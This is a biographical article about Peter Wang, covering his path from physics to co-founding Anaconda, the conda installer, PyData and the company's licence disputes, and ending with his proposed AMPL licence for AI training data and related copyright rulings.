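# Peter Wang: physicist, co-founder of Anaconda and its Chief AI Officer

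## From physics to the founding of Continuum Analytics

Peter Wang is a software developer who trained as a physicist and co-founded Anaconda, a company that supplies ready-built software for data analysis and AI in the programming language Python. He is now its Chief AI and Innovation Officer, according to Anaconda's biography *Peter Wang*, and has also been its president, chief technology officer and chief executive. The company started in Austin, Texas, as Continuum Analytics.

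### Python, NumPy and open source

Python is a general-purpose programming language that Guido van Rossum designed to be easy to read. A program called an interpreter carries out Python instructions as it reaches them, so a few lines typed at a keyboard run immediately. This makes Python slow for large calculations, because multiplying two lists of a million numbers in plain Python takes a million passes through the interpreter. In its early years, the language also had no proper way to represent a grid of numbers.

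Jim Hugunin filled that gap in 1995 with Numeric, a package (ready-made code that other programs can install and use). Travis Oliphant, later Wang's business partner, came across it in 1997 as a graduate student at the Mayo Clinic, where he was working out the stiffness of body tissue from MRI and ultrasound measurements. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Travis Oliphant*, he recounts that users later split between Numeric and a rival called Numarray, and that he wrote NumPy to bring them back together. He finished the first version in about four months, but it took about fourteen months to make it usable.

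NumPy gives Python arrays with any number of dimensions and does arithmetic on whole arrays using code already compiled into processor instructions. A scientist can multiply a million pairs of numbers with the single command "a * b". SciPy, which Oliphant and others first released in 2001, adds a much larger collection of mathematical functions for science and engineering.

Both packages are open source, so their licences let anyone use, study, change and share the code. A business therefore can't sustain itself by selling copies of NumPy, but it can charge for the time of people who know how to use it. Wang spent seven years at a firm that did this.

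### From Cornell to Enthought

Wang began programming as a child. In the Talk Python podcast interview *Catching up with the Anaconda distribution* (2019), he said that he got a PC when he first came to the United States and had been programming for almost as long as he had spoken English. At Cornell University, though, he earned a BA in physics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Peter Wang*, he said his formal training in computer science consisted of about two college courses, plus some cramming when he applied to graduate school.

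His first job after college, in the late 1990s, was writing high-performance computer graphics in C++. The language compiles to fast code but was awkward for the more abstract programming he wanted to do. He read about Python on Slashdot, a technology news site, around the time of version 1.5.2, and began using it at night. He could write a small working tool in an afternoon. A friend remarked that Python fit in his head, and Wang has used the phrase ever since to explain why people without programming training take to the language.

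It is a little unclear when this became paid work. According to *Peter Wang*, his author page on the publisher InformIT's site, he had been developing applications professionally in Python since 2001. By his own, less precise account, he worked in C++ by day and Python by night for a few years, then moved to Austin for a job in Python, and joined Enthought in about 2004. Both accounts could be true if he did some paid Python work before Enthought, though neither describes any.

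Eric Jones and Travis Vaught had founded Enthought in Austin in 2001. It sold scientific software, consulting and training, and published much of its code as open source. Wang designed and wrote applications there for clients including investment banks, high-frequency trading firms and oil companies. He has said the job suited him because he knew the science from his physics degree and the software engineering from his earlier work.

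In 2007 Enthought made him Director of Technical Architecture. He worked on technical design and was also the client liaison on high-profile projects, so he heard directly from banks and oil companies what they wanted from Python.

The code most clearly his own from this period is Chaco, an open-source toolkit for interactive two-dimensional plots. PyCon's 2013 conference biography, *Peter Wang*, credits him with writing it and with core work on the Enthought Tool Suite, the family of packages that includes it. With Chaco, a programmer can put a live chart inside an application, where the user can zoom in on a stretch of data or pick out points. Industrial clients could be very particular about such charts. Geoscientists, for instance, view well measurements in a format that hardly anyone else uses. Wang recalled in SaaS Club's *From 40M Free Users to 8-Figure ARR with Freemium SaaS* that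 the established oil-industry programs had displays polished over decades, while the Python side had whatever somebody could put together in a couple of months.

### Leaving to start a company

Wang met Oliphant in 2005 at the SciPy conference in Pasadena, a meeting for scientists who program in Python. Oliphant was then teaching engineering at Brigham Young University. His tenure application split the department, and the university told him to try again in two years. He called Eric Jones instead. He joined Enthought in 2007 and became its president. According to EuroPython's *Travis Oliphant*, the firm grew from 15 to 50 employees during his time there.

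The two men consulted together, including at investment banks in Manhattan, and Wang also did a job for a high-frequency trading firm. He says he changed his mind during this work. Banks and hedge funds could afford any software they liked, and they were choosing a free and rather unfinished set of Python packages. Scientists had adopted the packages for engineering calculations, as a substitute for the commercial program MATLAB, but the financial firms were also using them for ordinary business data. By around 2010 Wang had concluded that the small SciPy community could become something much bigger.

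In IdeaMensch's *Travis Oliphant*, Oliphant instead traces the idea of the company to 2011, when Wang went to Strata, a conference on "big data" (data sets too large for ordinary tools). He says at least half of the presentations used Python to describe how the speakers worked, yet no vendor on the exhibition floor was selling anything related to it. Wang, however, remembers people at one of his first Strata conferences asking why he was talking about Python at all, since the big-data systems of the day ran on Java. These memories can both be right, because the people doing the analysis had taken up Python but the people selling and buying systems had not noticed. The company set out to fill roughly that gap.

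Oliphant says the technical aims were to extend NumPy and its companion packages from one machine to many and to let Python users display their data in a web browser. Wang describes much the same aims, and says they also wanted to persuade businesses that Python was fit for serious use, which many still doubted.

Oliphant also says he wanted a company that could attract venture capital, a reason Wang leaves out. By his account, Enthought had tried and failed to make a business of supporting NumPy and SciPy, and made its money from tools for building desktop applications. He says that Jones disliked his starting the company with Wang and that the friendship did not survive. He adds that there are two sides to the story but declined to go into them. Wang, on the same podcast, goes straight from the bank work to the new company without mentioning a dispute.

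Accounts of the founding date differ, with InformIT giving 2011 and Wang January 2012. The best evidence is *Transition to Continuum*, a post Oliphant published on 7 January 2012. He wrote that he had left the presidency of Enthought on 1 January to start Continuum Analytics with Wang and others, and that the company had a bare website. The idea and planning therefore date from 2011, and the company opened in the first days of 2012. Oliphant became chief executive and Wang president, an arrangement that lasted five years by Wang's account.

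### The problem conda solved

Neither founder had planned to work on software installation, which Wang says the company stumbled into. Most users know the company for what that work produced.

The difficulty comes from the compiled code that makes NumPy and similar packages fast. A package written only in Python is a set of text files that will run almost anywhere, but someone has to compile any C or Fortran parts for each operating system and type of processor, with matching settings. The result often depends on other compiled libraries that are not Python packages. In 2012, scientists on Windows who wanted such a package often had to compile it themselves or go without.

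Wang illustrates the problem with OpenCV, an image-processing package, and PyTorch, a machine-learning package. (PyTorch came out some years after 2012, but the problem is the same.) Both can depend on libjpeg, a compiled library that reads JPEG files. In his example, OpenCV needs version 8 of libjpeg and PyTorch needs version 9. The two versions lay out data differently in memory, so code compiled for one may crash with the other. If both packages look for libjpeg in the same shared folder, installing PyTorch after OpenCV overwrites version 8 with version 9, and OpenCV stops working.

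Conda, the open-source installer that Continuum built, handles this by treating libjpeg as a separate package with its own version number. Every other package carries a list of the versions it can work with, and before installing anything, conda searches for a combination that satisfies all the lists. If a build of OpenCV also works with version 9, conda picks that build and the conflict disappears. If no combination exists, conda reports that and leaves the working installation unchanged.

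The second step is the environment, a separate folder with its own copy of Python, packages and compiled libraries. The user makes one environment for OpenCV with version 8 and another for PyTorch with version 9. Each program uses only the version in its own environment, so both can run on the same computer. To save disk space, conda links to files it already has, where it can, instead of copying them.

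Environments don't help someone who needs OpenCV and PyTorch in the same program. Somebody has to compile both packages against the same libjpeg in advance. Distributions, which are tested collections of packages delivered together, exist to do this, and Continuum's was Anaconda. Wang compares the task to Lego. Someone who moulds bricks for private use can make the studs any size, but people who want to join their bricks have to agree on a standard.

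According to the history published by conda-forge, a volunteer project that builds packages for conda, Continuum announced version 0.8 of its Anaconda distribution at the SciPy conference in 2012, then released conda 1.0 that September. Both founders give the same reason for not leaving the job to Python's core developers. They say they raised the problem with van Rossum at an early meeting of Python data users, and he suggested that their needs were unusual enough for them to build something themselves.

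Pip, Python's standard installer, is older than conda, although Wang has said it came later. Python users were already moving to pip when Continuum began, and Continuum's developers examined it before writing conda. Pip did little at the time for packages with compiled parts, which is the important part of Wang's explanation.

Conda was the work of several people, though the trade publication BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2017* (2017) credits it to Oliphant and Wang. By late 2013 the people working on it included Oliphant, Wang, Ilan Schnell, Bryan Van de Ven, Mark Wiebe, Trent Nelson, Aaron Meurer and Andy Terrel. In conda-forge's account, which does not mention Wang, Schnell developed the company's internal recipes, the instructions for compiling each package, while Meurer led conda itself and its companion tool for building packages. PyData's 2016 biography *Peter Wang* describes his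 work as product engineering and software architecture for the Anaconda platform and two other projects, Bokeh and Blaze. That makes him one of conda's designers and a co-founder who put the company's money into the problem, which is a different kind of credit from the one he has for Chaco.

### Living on consulting and research money

For about its first three years, Continuum earned most of its revenue from consulting and training, the trade its founders had learned at Enthought. Wang says friends and family also put in a couple of million dollars. Profits from client work paid for conda, websites for sharing packages, and efforts to build a following, including the PyData conferences and the nonprofit NumFOCUS.

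The other source was the US government. In December 2012 Oliphant told the NumPy mailing list that Continuum had received at least $3 million from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (quoted in Čertík, 2012, *DARPA funding for Blaze and passing the NumPy torch*). The money came from XDATA, a programme for work on very large data sets. Oliphant thinks luck played a part. The DARPA manager Chris White remembered his name from a NumPy manual that Oliphant had sold on his own website years earlier, promising to make it free once it had earned a set sum. With a seed round and a research contract of this size, Continuum was only loosely "bootstrapping", or growing without outside investors, as Wang's interviewer on SaaS Club described these years.

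The DARPA money went to three tools. Bokeh lets a Python programmer make interactive charts that open in a web browser. Blaze was an attempt to extend NumPy's way of working to data too large for one computer's memory. Numba compiles Python functions into fast machine code, so scientists can use Python where they once needed C. A fourth tool, Dask, followed. It splits a large calculation into pieces that run at the same time, on one machine or many.

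Bokeh is the closest of the four to Wang's own interests. He has said that he started the company partly to have something like D3, a popular toolkit for charts in web pages, for Python, and Bokeh fits that description. Super Data Science Podcast's *NumPy, SciPy and the Economics of Open-Source* credits Oliphant with creating Numba, but describes him as only an organising influence on conda and Dask.

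This was a lot for a young consulting firm to build at once. Oliphant later told IdeaMensch that he had taken on too big a problem at the start, had often put too few people on it, and should have hired a project manager sooner. He says that Microsoft offered to buy the company in 2014, but that the offer came from someone two levels below the chief executive, at a time when Microsoft was more interested in R, a rival language for statistics. He thinks he would probably be working at Microsoft if a more senior executive had made the offer.

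## PyData, NumFOCUS and the years as chief executive

Continuum Analytics was two months old when it launched PyData, a series of conferences for people who analyse data with Python. The first event was a workshop at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, on 2 and 3 March 2012. According to PyData, well-known developers taught tutorials, people stayed on Friday night to program together, and there wasn't room for everyone who wanted to come.

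Guido van Rossum, Python's designer, joined a panel there on what scientists needed from the language. An invitation to Python's core developers, *A panel with Guido/python-dev on scientific uses and Python 3* (2012), lists Wang among the NumPy and SciPy developers due to take part. PyVideo's *Workshop Panel with Guido van Rossum* does not name him as a panellist, though its list may be incomplete. This was probably the meeting where van Rossum suggested that the data analysts build their own installer.

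The organisers then booked a much larger venue in New York, and the event sold out. PyData (2012) gives the dates as 26 and 27 October, while PyData's *Conference Mission* lists it in November. October is almost certainly right, because the organisers later joked that Hurricane Sandy had tried to attend, and Sandy reached New York on 29 October. By the end of 2014 there had been nine PyData events, including conferences in Boston, London and Berlin. They combined beginner lessons with advanced workshops, and relied on modest ticket prices and commercial sponsors.

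On its 2019 speaker page, PyData calls Wang its creator, and he has said that he and Oliphant set it up as part of their push to get businesses using Python. NumFOCUS credits Continuum, rather than any one person, with launching the first event. The two accounts are consistent if Wang led the effort and the company paid for it.

### His part in NumFOCUS

Money from PyData events also went to NumFOCUS, a nonprofit that supports open-source scientific software. Most such projects are groups of volunteers with no legal existence. NumPy, for example, has no bank account to receive a $100,000 grant from a foundation and nobody who can sign the contract. NumFOCUS acts as the project's fiscal sponsor, receiving the money as a registered charity and paying it out for the project's work.

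The US government granted NumFOCUS charitable status in the autumn of 2012. Its first sponsored project was IPython, a tool for running Python interactively, which Microsoft supported with a large donation in 2013. According to a talk description in AI Council's *Technical Talks*, NumFOCUS later had more than 50 sponsored projects and 60 affiliated ones, including NumPy, SciPy and pandas, a package for working with tables of data.

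Wang's biographies differ on his role in NumFOCUS. Software Heritage's biography describes him as a co-founder, while a listing on The Org describes him as an adviser. He is not among the six founding board members named in the history published by NumFOCUS: Oliphant, Fernando Pérez, Perry Greenfield, John Hunter, Jarrod Millman and Anthony Scopatz.

Wang's company, Continuum, provided NumFOCUS's first office and support staff and paid the salary of its executive director, Leah Silen, at a time when Oliphant says the startup was short of cash. As Continuum's president, Wang could fairly claim to have helped get NumFOCUS started, but "co-founder" suggests a formal position that he does not have in the charity's own history.

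The description of him as an adviser is plausible, since NumFOCUS had an advisory council separate from its board (NumFOCUS, 2020). He does not seem to have been a director in recent years. The NumFOCUS minutes for 2 April 2025 list five directors as present and none as absent, and he is not among them.

### From president to chief executive

By January 2019 Wang was chief technology officer, and Continuum had renamed itself Anaconda. He told Talk Python that potential customers often didn't recognise the name Continuum, but turned out to be enthusiastic users of its Anaconda distribution. The founders had put off the change because they feared it would alarm open-source developers. He said some of these developers already distrusted the company because it was a business, even though it had published its build tools and recipes from the beginning.

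As chief technology officer, Wang ran the open-source and community group, not the engineers who built Anaconda's commercial products. He also spoke at customers' internal events, because he thought very few people were making the case for Python to industry.

Later that year he replaced Scott Collison as chief executive. His announcement for Anaconda is undated, but BigDATAwire reprinted it as *Anaconda Appoints Peter Wang as CEO* (2019) on 10 October 2019, so the appointment came on that day or shortly before. Wang credited Collison with turning an open-source consultancy into a true product company. He said he was excited to lead it, and that Anaconda would keep showing how a business could "play well with the community ethos".

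In February 2025, in High Signal's *What Comes After Code?*, Wang said he had taken the chief executive job as an interim and then stayed for years, though he had much preferred being chief technology officer. He said much of the work involved personnel, investors and administration, which he could do but did not consider his strength.

Nothing in the 2019 announcement suggests that the arrangement was temporary. The later account could still be true, because a new chief executive has good reasons not to tell customers that he would prefer other work. Either way, Wang held the post for more than four years, until he moved to his present role in January 2024. During that time, Anaconda began requiring large organisations to pay for its packages.

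### Charging for a free product

Anaconda charges large organisations for copies of NumPy and other free packages that its engineers have compiled, tested together and put on its servers. In a 2024 explanation of its terms, Anaconda compares itself to Red Hat and Canonical, which distribute the open-source operating system Linux. A bank could compile the packages itself, but it would need staff who know how, and they would have to repeat the work whenever a package changed.

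Much of the later anger came from confusion between three things with similar names:

- **Conda** is the installer. It is open source, free for everyone, and Anaconda no longer governs it alone.
- **Conda-forge** is a collection of packages that volunteers build. Anaconda hosts the files without charge, and they are free for everyone.
- **The Anaconda repository** is the company's own collection, which conda users know as the "defaults" channel. Only this one requires payment, and only from some organisations.

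Suppose two employees of a large bank each install NumPy by typing "conda install numpy". One set up conda with Miniconda, a small installer from Anaconda that fetches packages from the company's repository unless the user changes a setting, so the bank needs a licence for the download. The other used Miniforge, an installer from the conda-forge volunteers, so that copy of NumPy comes from conda-forge and the bank owes nothing for it.

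Anaconda has a very large number of users compared with its revenue. SciPy's installation page once listed more than 15 million, according to a passage quoted in *Response to Anaconda switch to paid plans*, a discussion among scientific Python developers. The title of Wang's SaaS Club interview gives 40 million free users and an "8-figure" annual recurring revenue, which means $10 million to $100 million a year from subscriptions. Even at the top of that range, the company would earn less than $2.50 a year for each free user. It therefore depends on a fairly small number of large employers.

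Some of the income goes back into open source. Anaconda said in 2024 that it had spent over $30 million in twelve years creating and maintaining projects, including conda, Numba, Bokeh and Dask. Wang gave a vaguer figure of tens of millions of dollars over a decade in *A Letter to Our Community from Peter Wang, Co-Founder of Anaconda* (2025). The company gives no breakdown, so it's hard to tell whether the $30 million includes DARPA-funded work. Wang also lists conda-forge's 27,000 packages among the company's investments. Anaconda pays for the hosting and employs some of the contributors, but says it does not build those packages.

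PyScript, which Anaconda launched while Wang was chief executive, is a clearer example of the company paying for something new. It runs Python inside a web browser. Normally, a web page that needs Python sends the work to a server, which somebody has to set up and pay for. With PyScript, the reader's computer does it instead. A teacher can publish a page with a live chart and the code behind it, and students can change the code without installing anything.

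### The licence dispute

Anaconda introduced the paid terms in 2020 to cover the cost of maintaining and hosting its packages. The packages stayed free for individuals, education and organisations with fewer than 200 people, but larger organisations needed a licence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, told its staff in *Bulletin 602* that the licence requirement applied to them because they did not use Anaconda solely for research.

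Few users seem to have noticed at first. People without a licence could still download from the repository. When Anaconda later sued the computer maker Dell, it said it relied on "an honor system", according to Bloomberg Law's *Dell Infringed AI Software for Four Years, Anaconda Says in Suit* (2024).

On 30 March, about two months after Wang stopped being chief executive, Anaconda (2024) introduced stricter terms. They required a paid licence from any organisation with 200 or more employees or contractors, explicitly including governments and nonprofits. Educational institutions were exempt only when they used the software for a "curriculum-based course". Read literally, the terms let a large university teach statistics with Anaconda for free but required a licence for a biologist there to analyse an experiment. The company also reserved the right to monitor use to check that it was part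 of a course.

Anaconda has said it only meant to consolidate and tidy the legal language. If so, the drafting was careless, because limiting free use to courses is a substantive change for any research university.

Research institutions felt the consequences in August 2024. In *Anaconda's 2024 terms of service changes*, Fisher and Rodríguez-Guerra Pedregal (2024) reported that Anaconda had begun sending legal demands to nonprofit research institutions and threatening to bill them for past use. Matt Fisher works at a small nonprofit research organisation inside a university. Prices for large organisations started at $50 per user per month, so an institute with 200 scientists using the software would have owed at least $120,000 a year.

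Wang responded on LinkedIn that Anaconda's installers and repositories were free for teaching, learning and research at accredited educational institutions worldwide. He said the company's lawyers were reviewing the terms to make this clearer, and that the company was considering flexible prices for large nonprofits. SunPy's *Anaconda packages are not “free”* (2024), a notice from a project that makes solar physics software, quoted the post and mistakenly called him the chief executive.

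Fisher and Rodríguez-Guerra Pedregal pointed out that his promise on research directly contradicted the written terms, and said they would not feel comfortable relying on it. Wang was probably describing what the company wanted, but a university's lawyers have to go by the contract. Anaconda's longer explanation had the same weakness, because it told academic researchers they could use the software for free but ended with a disclaimer that it was not legally binding.

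Some institutions did not wait for new wording. The University of Virginia switched its computing service to Miniforge on 15 October (UVA Research Computing, *Transition from Anaconda to Miniforge*, 2024). In early November, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan asked its lawyers to review the terms. Anaconda had by then eased the restrictions on academic research, but OIST (2024) still considered the remaining limits on sharing, embedding and outside access a "legal minefield".

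SunPy told its users to remove Anaconda and install Miniforge. They could do this because conda and conda-forge were free and already worked together. Fisher and Rodríguez-Guerra Pedregal advised people to keep using conda but change where their packages came from, and warned employers against banning the conda command.

### What each side had to say

Anaconda defends its paid terms mainly on the basis of cost. It pays for servers, bandwidth and the computing time to compile packages, and says that hosting the free community site, which includes conda-forge, costs it millions of dollars a year. Wang argues that large companies, which make money with these tools, should contribute to the upkeep, and that their payments keep the software free for everyone else. He was worried about funding before any of the paid terms existed, and asked in the Talk Python interview what was broken if the industry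 couldn't fund even ten full-time people for the fundamental Python projects.

The critics mostly object to how the company went about charging. Anaconda and Miniconda fetch packages from the paid repository by default, so users can put their employer in breach without choosing to. The company replies, correctly, that anyone can change this setting, but that only helps people who know the setting matters, and many users learned conda when everything was free. I would not fault the company for charging, since somebody has to pay for the servers.

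The demands for back payment are harder to defend, at least those sent to researchers who had good reason to think their use was free.

Wang conceded part of this in his letter of 29 May 2025. He expressed regret for the confusion and frustration of the year before and wrote, "We should have done better." He said the company had changed both its terms and how it enforced them, and that it might have damaged the community's trust.

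### The 2025 terms and the Intel suit

The letter introduced new terms, which took effect on 15 July 2025. Accredited universities can use Anaconda for free, for research as well as teaching. So can research organisations and most nonprofits, though Anaconda's *You Spoke, We Listened* (2025) excludes government bodies, national laboratories, private foundations, military research and nonprofits with revenue above $1 billion. The terms formalised most of what Wang had promised on LinkedIn about eleven months earlier.

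Businesses with more than 200 employees and contractors still have to pay. Under Anaconda's *Terms of Service*, this includes packages they fetch from the company's repository through Miniconda, so the critics' point about defaults still applies to them. An AI agent or an automated test also counts as a "user", and each download without an account or other identifier counts as a separate user, so a company whose test system fetches packages anonymously a hundred times could in principle need a hundred licences. Large computing clusters cost extra, but Anaconda's *Academic Policy* exempts universities from that restriction for non-commercial educational work.

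Anaconda also sued the chipmaker Intel in Delaware on 8 August 2024, according to Law360's *Anaconda, Inc. v. Intel Corporation* (2024). Intel had once paid for a licence. Brittain reported for Reuters, in *Intel sued for copyright infringement over AI software*, that Anaconda accused Intel of continuing to use the software after the licence expired and of using it to improve its own AI products.

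The blogger thehftguy, who is openly hostile to Anaconda but quotes from the court papers, says Intel replied that Anaconda had promoted its software as "always free" and that Intel had relied on this. Intel also disputed whether the complaint clearly defined the "Anaconda Distribution". The aircraft maker Airbus sued Anaconda in February 2025 and argued that the distribution is a collection of other people's open-source packages, and that Anaconda cannot claim copyright in it.

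If a court accepted that argument in full, Anaconda could still charge for access to its servers, but it would have a much harder time suing over copies that companies had already made.

The Intel case had not got that far by the summer of 2025. Intel had asked the judge to strike out Anaconda's demands for legal fees and for statutory damages, which are set by law and can be claimed by a copyright owner without proof of actual losses. On 14 July, in *Anaconda, Inc. v. Intel Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused because Intel had not shown that leaving the demands in would harm it. Intel could still argue later that Anaconda could not recover the money, and the judge did not decide whether Intel had infringed.

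## Chief AI Officer and the proposed licence for training data

On 30 January 2024, Anaconda (2024) announced that Wang would become Chief AI and Innovation Officer. Barry Libert, a board member for four years, replaced him as chief executive. Wang stayed on the board and took charge of a new AI Incubator, an internal research group meant to improve Python's performance in AI work and make the company more competitive.

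In the announcement, Anaconda presented the change as a step in its growth. It said it had fifteen times as many business customers as in 2020, when it began charging large organisations, and had just had its best quarter for revenue. It had also cut its "burn", the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in, by 65%, though this suggests it was still losing money.

Wang himself said in Talk Python's *Anaconda Toolbox for Excel and more with Peter Wang* (2024) that he took the job to work out what a company built on Python for data science should become now that AI was changing the field. He told High Signal that this needed somebody with real technical knowledge, and that the company couldn't just hire a consultant to tell it the answer. This is believable, since he had never much liked being chief executive, but it doesn't explain the timing of the change.

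David DeSanto, previously chief product officer at GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, succeeded Libert as chief executive. Anaconda (2025) announced his appointment on 16 October 2025 without mentioning Libert, so it is unclear when Libert left. Wang kept his post under DeSanto. Anaconda's *The Leadership Team* page lists both men, and in September 2026 the company's biography of Wang still described him as head of the Incubator.

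It is hard to say what the Incubator has produced. Since 2024 Anaconda has released AI Navigator, a program for running language models on one's own computer, which fits Wang's expectation that useful models will get smaller. In May 2025 it launched the Anaconda AI Platform, which combines its tested packages with security checks and controls on what employees may use. Wang promoted both. The Incubator may have contributed to these products, but Anaconda does not seem to have publicly credited it with any finished product. SiliconANGLE's *Anaconda releases data science platform optimized for open-source development* (2025) quotes Wang at length on the platform without mentioning the Incubator.

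The proposed licence for training data is the project most clearly Wang's own in these years. He says he began work on it around mid-2023, while he was still chief executive.

### The case for a new licence

Wang's working title for the proposed licence is AMPL, short for Anaconda ML Public License. It would let the maker of an essay, picture or program state how AI developers may use the work as training data, the material from which a model learns. He explained the idea most fully in December 2024, in *Peter Wang on AI, Copyright, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show.

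His argument begins with copyright, which lets an author stop other people from copying a work but protects only its expression, meaning the particular words or images, not its ideas. Anyone can learn to cook from a recipe book and open a restaurant, but they can't print and sell copies of the book. US law also allows some copying without permission as "fair use", for purposes such as parody and criticism. Courts decide whether a use is fair by considering its purpose, the kind of work, how much of it the user took and whether the use harms the market for the original.

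AI training fits badly into this scheme. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training material well. The finished model mostly produces new text that draws on the ideas and style of that material. It does not normally store the essays as files, though it can sometimes reproduce passages from them.

Wang explains the difference with an image from John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a campaigner for internet freedom. Barlow's essay *Selling Wine Without Bottles* compares ideas to wine and the books or records that carry them to bottles. People want the wine, but the law and the market deal in bottles. For Wang, a language model is like a device that draws wine out of a sealed bottle and leaves the original full, which a law about copying bottles hardly covers.

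He is not entirely consistent here. Earlier in the same interview he asked how a model that can imitate an artist differs from a compressed file of the artist's pictures, with the prompt as the password. If models worked like that, ordinary copyright would be enough, because a compressed copy is still a copy. His case for a new licence assumes instead that the model takes in ideas and style without keeping the pictures.

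Copyright covers software, but people usually use a program under a licence that sets out what they may do. Wang thinks creators could license their work for AI training in the same way, with terms that also cover matters outside copyright, such as privacy and a person's voice or likeness. He gives the example of a voice actor who sells the rights to a recording for an insurance advertisement, but may never have agreed to let the buyer train an AI to imitate their voice.

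Wang gave another reason for the licence on High Signal. Most AI developers don't disclose their training data because they expect legal trouble if they do. If the data came with permission to use it, they could say openly what they had trained a model on, and people could collaborate on AI more as they do on open-source software.

### What he gets wrong about copyright history

Wang uses history to argue, correctly, that copyright is an economic bargain that governments made and can change. The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights for limited times, to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts".

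Some of Wang's dates are wrong. He puts the Statute of Anne, the English law that first gave authors a general copyright, about 150 years before the Constitution, but it took effect in 1710, 77 years before the Constitution was drafted. He says software copyright began in 1976, after a test by Columbia law students, but the US Copyright Office registered two programs from a Columbia law student in 1964, and Congress added an explicit definition of computer programs to the copyright statute in 1980. He dates Barlow's essay to around 2000, but it is from the early 1990s.

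None of this damages his argument. A more serious difficulty is that the Copyright Act of 1976 expressly excludes ideas from protection so that people can build on each other's work. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used family of free licences, adds that machines use even copyrighted works largely for their facts and ideas, which already belong to everyone.

Wang seems to take this seriously. He told Rutt that a society in which people could own thoughts would be unworkable, and he was uneasy even about owning words. AMPL is meant to give creators a say in how AI developers use their work without making ideas into property. That distinction is hard to draw, because a rule about who may learn from an essay already gives some control over its ideas.

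### How the terms would work

AMPL would be a family of licences with terms that creators could combine. Wang describes it as a cross between the Creative Commons licences and the GPL, a software licence whose "copyleft" rule requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to pass on the same freedoms to its users. Under AMPL, some duties would similarly pass from the training data to a model trained on it.

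For example, an essayist might allow AI training on a new online essay if the resulting model is free for teachers and researchers, and require payment once the model earns more than a certain amount. Wang suggested both kinds of condition, but he has not set a threshold or a rate.

Suppose a company trains a model on a million works with these terms, gives universities free access, and charges everyone else. The threshold is $10 million a year, and the company owes the authors 1% of anything it earns above that. In the first year it earns $4 million and owes nothing. In the second it earns $30 million, so it owes 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, which is 20 cents a work if shared equally.

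Now a second company trains the model further to draft contracts. The company has never seen the essay, but its product depends on a model trained on it. If the duty passes to each later developer, as Wang intends, the second company must also give teachers and researchers free access, and its revenue may count towards a payment.

At these rates the essayist earns almost nothing, so the free access for teachers may be worth more than the money. Somebody also has to record which works went into which model. Because nobody can easily separate one essay's influence from the rest of the weights, each author's terms in effect apply to the whole model. If another author forbids a use that the essayist requires, the company has to leave out one of the two works.

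"Free for teachers and researchers" would need a careful definition as well, as the 2024 dispute over Anaconda's own terms had shown.

Other licences have included similar conditions. The legal researcher Ramya Chandrasekhar, in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, describes one from the University of Pretoria for datasets in African languages. Users in developing countries pay no royalties, while those in richer countries must give something back, such as money, partnerships or know-how. The Allen Institute for AI released its Dolma dataset under a licence that required reports on new uses, then changed to a more permissive one after the community objected. AMPL would require more of developers than Dolma's original licence did.

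### Whether anyone would have to comply

A licence is a permission with conditions. The GPL works because copying a program without permission usually infringes copyright, so a company that breaks the conditions has no right to distribute the program. If AI training is fair use, a developer doesn't need the essayist's permission and can ignore her conditions.

Three US rulings from 2025 bear on this:

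- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in February, a judge rejected a fair-use defence. Ross had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal cases to build a competing legal search tool, which did not generate text.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June, a judge held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.
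- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days later, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

All three rulings came from trial courts, so they don't bind other judges. That November, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson still treated training data as the biggest issue in generative AI lawsuits, in a talk included in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026).

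The *Bartz* ruling is probably the most awkward one for AMPL. The settlement was expensive, but it arose from how Anthropic got the books. A company that lawfully obtains an essay and trains on it could cite the same ruling to argue that it owes the author nothing.

Wang says AMPL should rest on the moral rights of a creator, which he considers deeper than copyright. Moral rights exist in law, and are strong in France but narrow in the United States. They mostly protect an author's name and the integrity of the work, and don't generally include a right to payment for AI training.

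A contract is more practical. A publisher could put the essay behind a login and require readers to accept the terms first. The terms would bind whoever agreed to them, but not a developer who found a copy elsewhere. Rights holders are in a somewhat better position in the European Union, where a 2019 directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. An AMPL notice might therefore count as a reservation there, though it is much less clear that it could impose duties on the finished model. Chandrasekhar found no legal certainty about how copyleft duties pass from training data to a model's outputs, and said that individual creators would struggle to track violations.

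The writer Molly White is sceptical of the whole approach and sees "no indication that tightening the license even works", because large AI companies already train on works whose authors reserve every right. Wang would reply that AMPL is primarily a way to signal a preference, and that some companies want to respect it. He compares the result to fair trade. Businesses that build chatbots would rather use a model that won't get them sued, and he thinks most authors are happy to help education and research so long as the model doesn't compete with them for work. This is a reasonable hope for careful companies, but it does nothing to stop developers who don't care what authors prefer.

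Rutt also objected that new restrictions could favour companies that have already collected their data. If essays published from now on carry conditions and the old ones don't, a newcomer faces costs that its established rivals avoided. Wang answered that anyone using unlabelled data is gambling on what the courts decide. That answer was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* partly favoured companies that had taken the gamble. A revenue threshold would help small newcomers a little, since they would owe nothing at first.

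Wang pointed out that training can move abroad. A finished model fits on a flash drive, so a developer can train it in a country with permissive rules and carry the weights home. Japan, for instance, has since 2019 allowed copying for data analysis, including commercial AI training, with some exceptions. Wang expects companies to look for countries with favourable rules but offered no way to prevent it. This evidence supports Rutt's conclusion that AMPL would eventually need legislation behind it.

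### The plan to begin with Bluesky

Wang hoped to start with Bluesky, a social network whose public posts anyone can collect through an open data stream. Users would choose their terms once, in their profile, and the choice would apply to everything they posted.

A dispute had just shown why they might want to. On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a librarian at the AI platform Hugging Face, uploaded a dataset of one million Bluesky posts for machine-learning research. According to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024), he removed it the next day and apologised after a backlash. 404 Media reported that other people then published larger datasets, including one of almost 300 million posts. Wang said that the posts were public, but that what people may legally do with them is a separate question from what their writers want.

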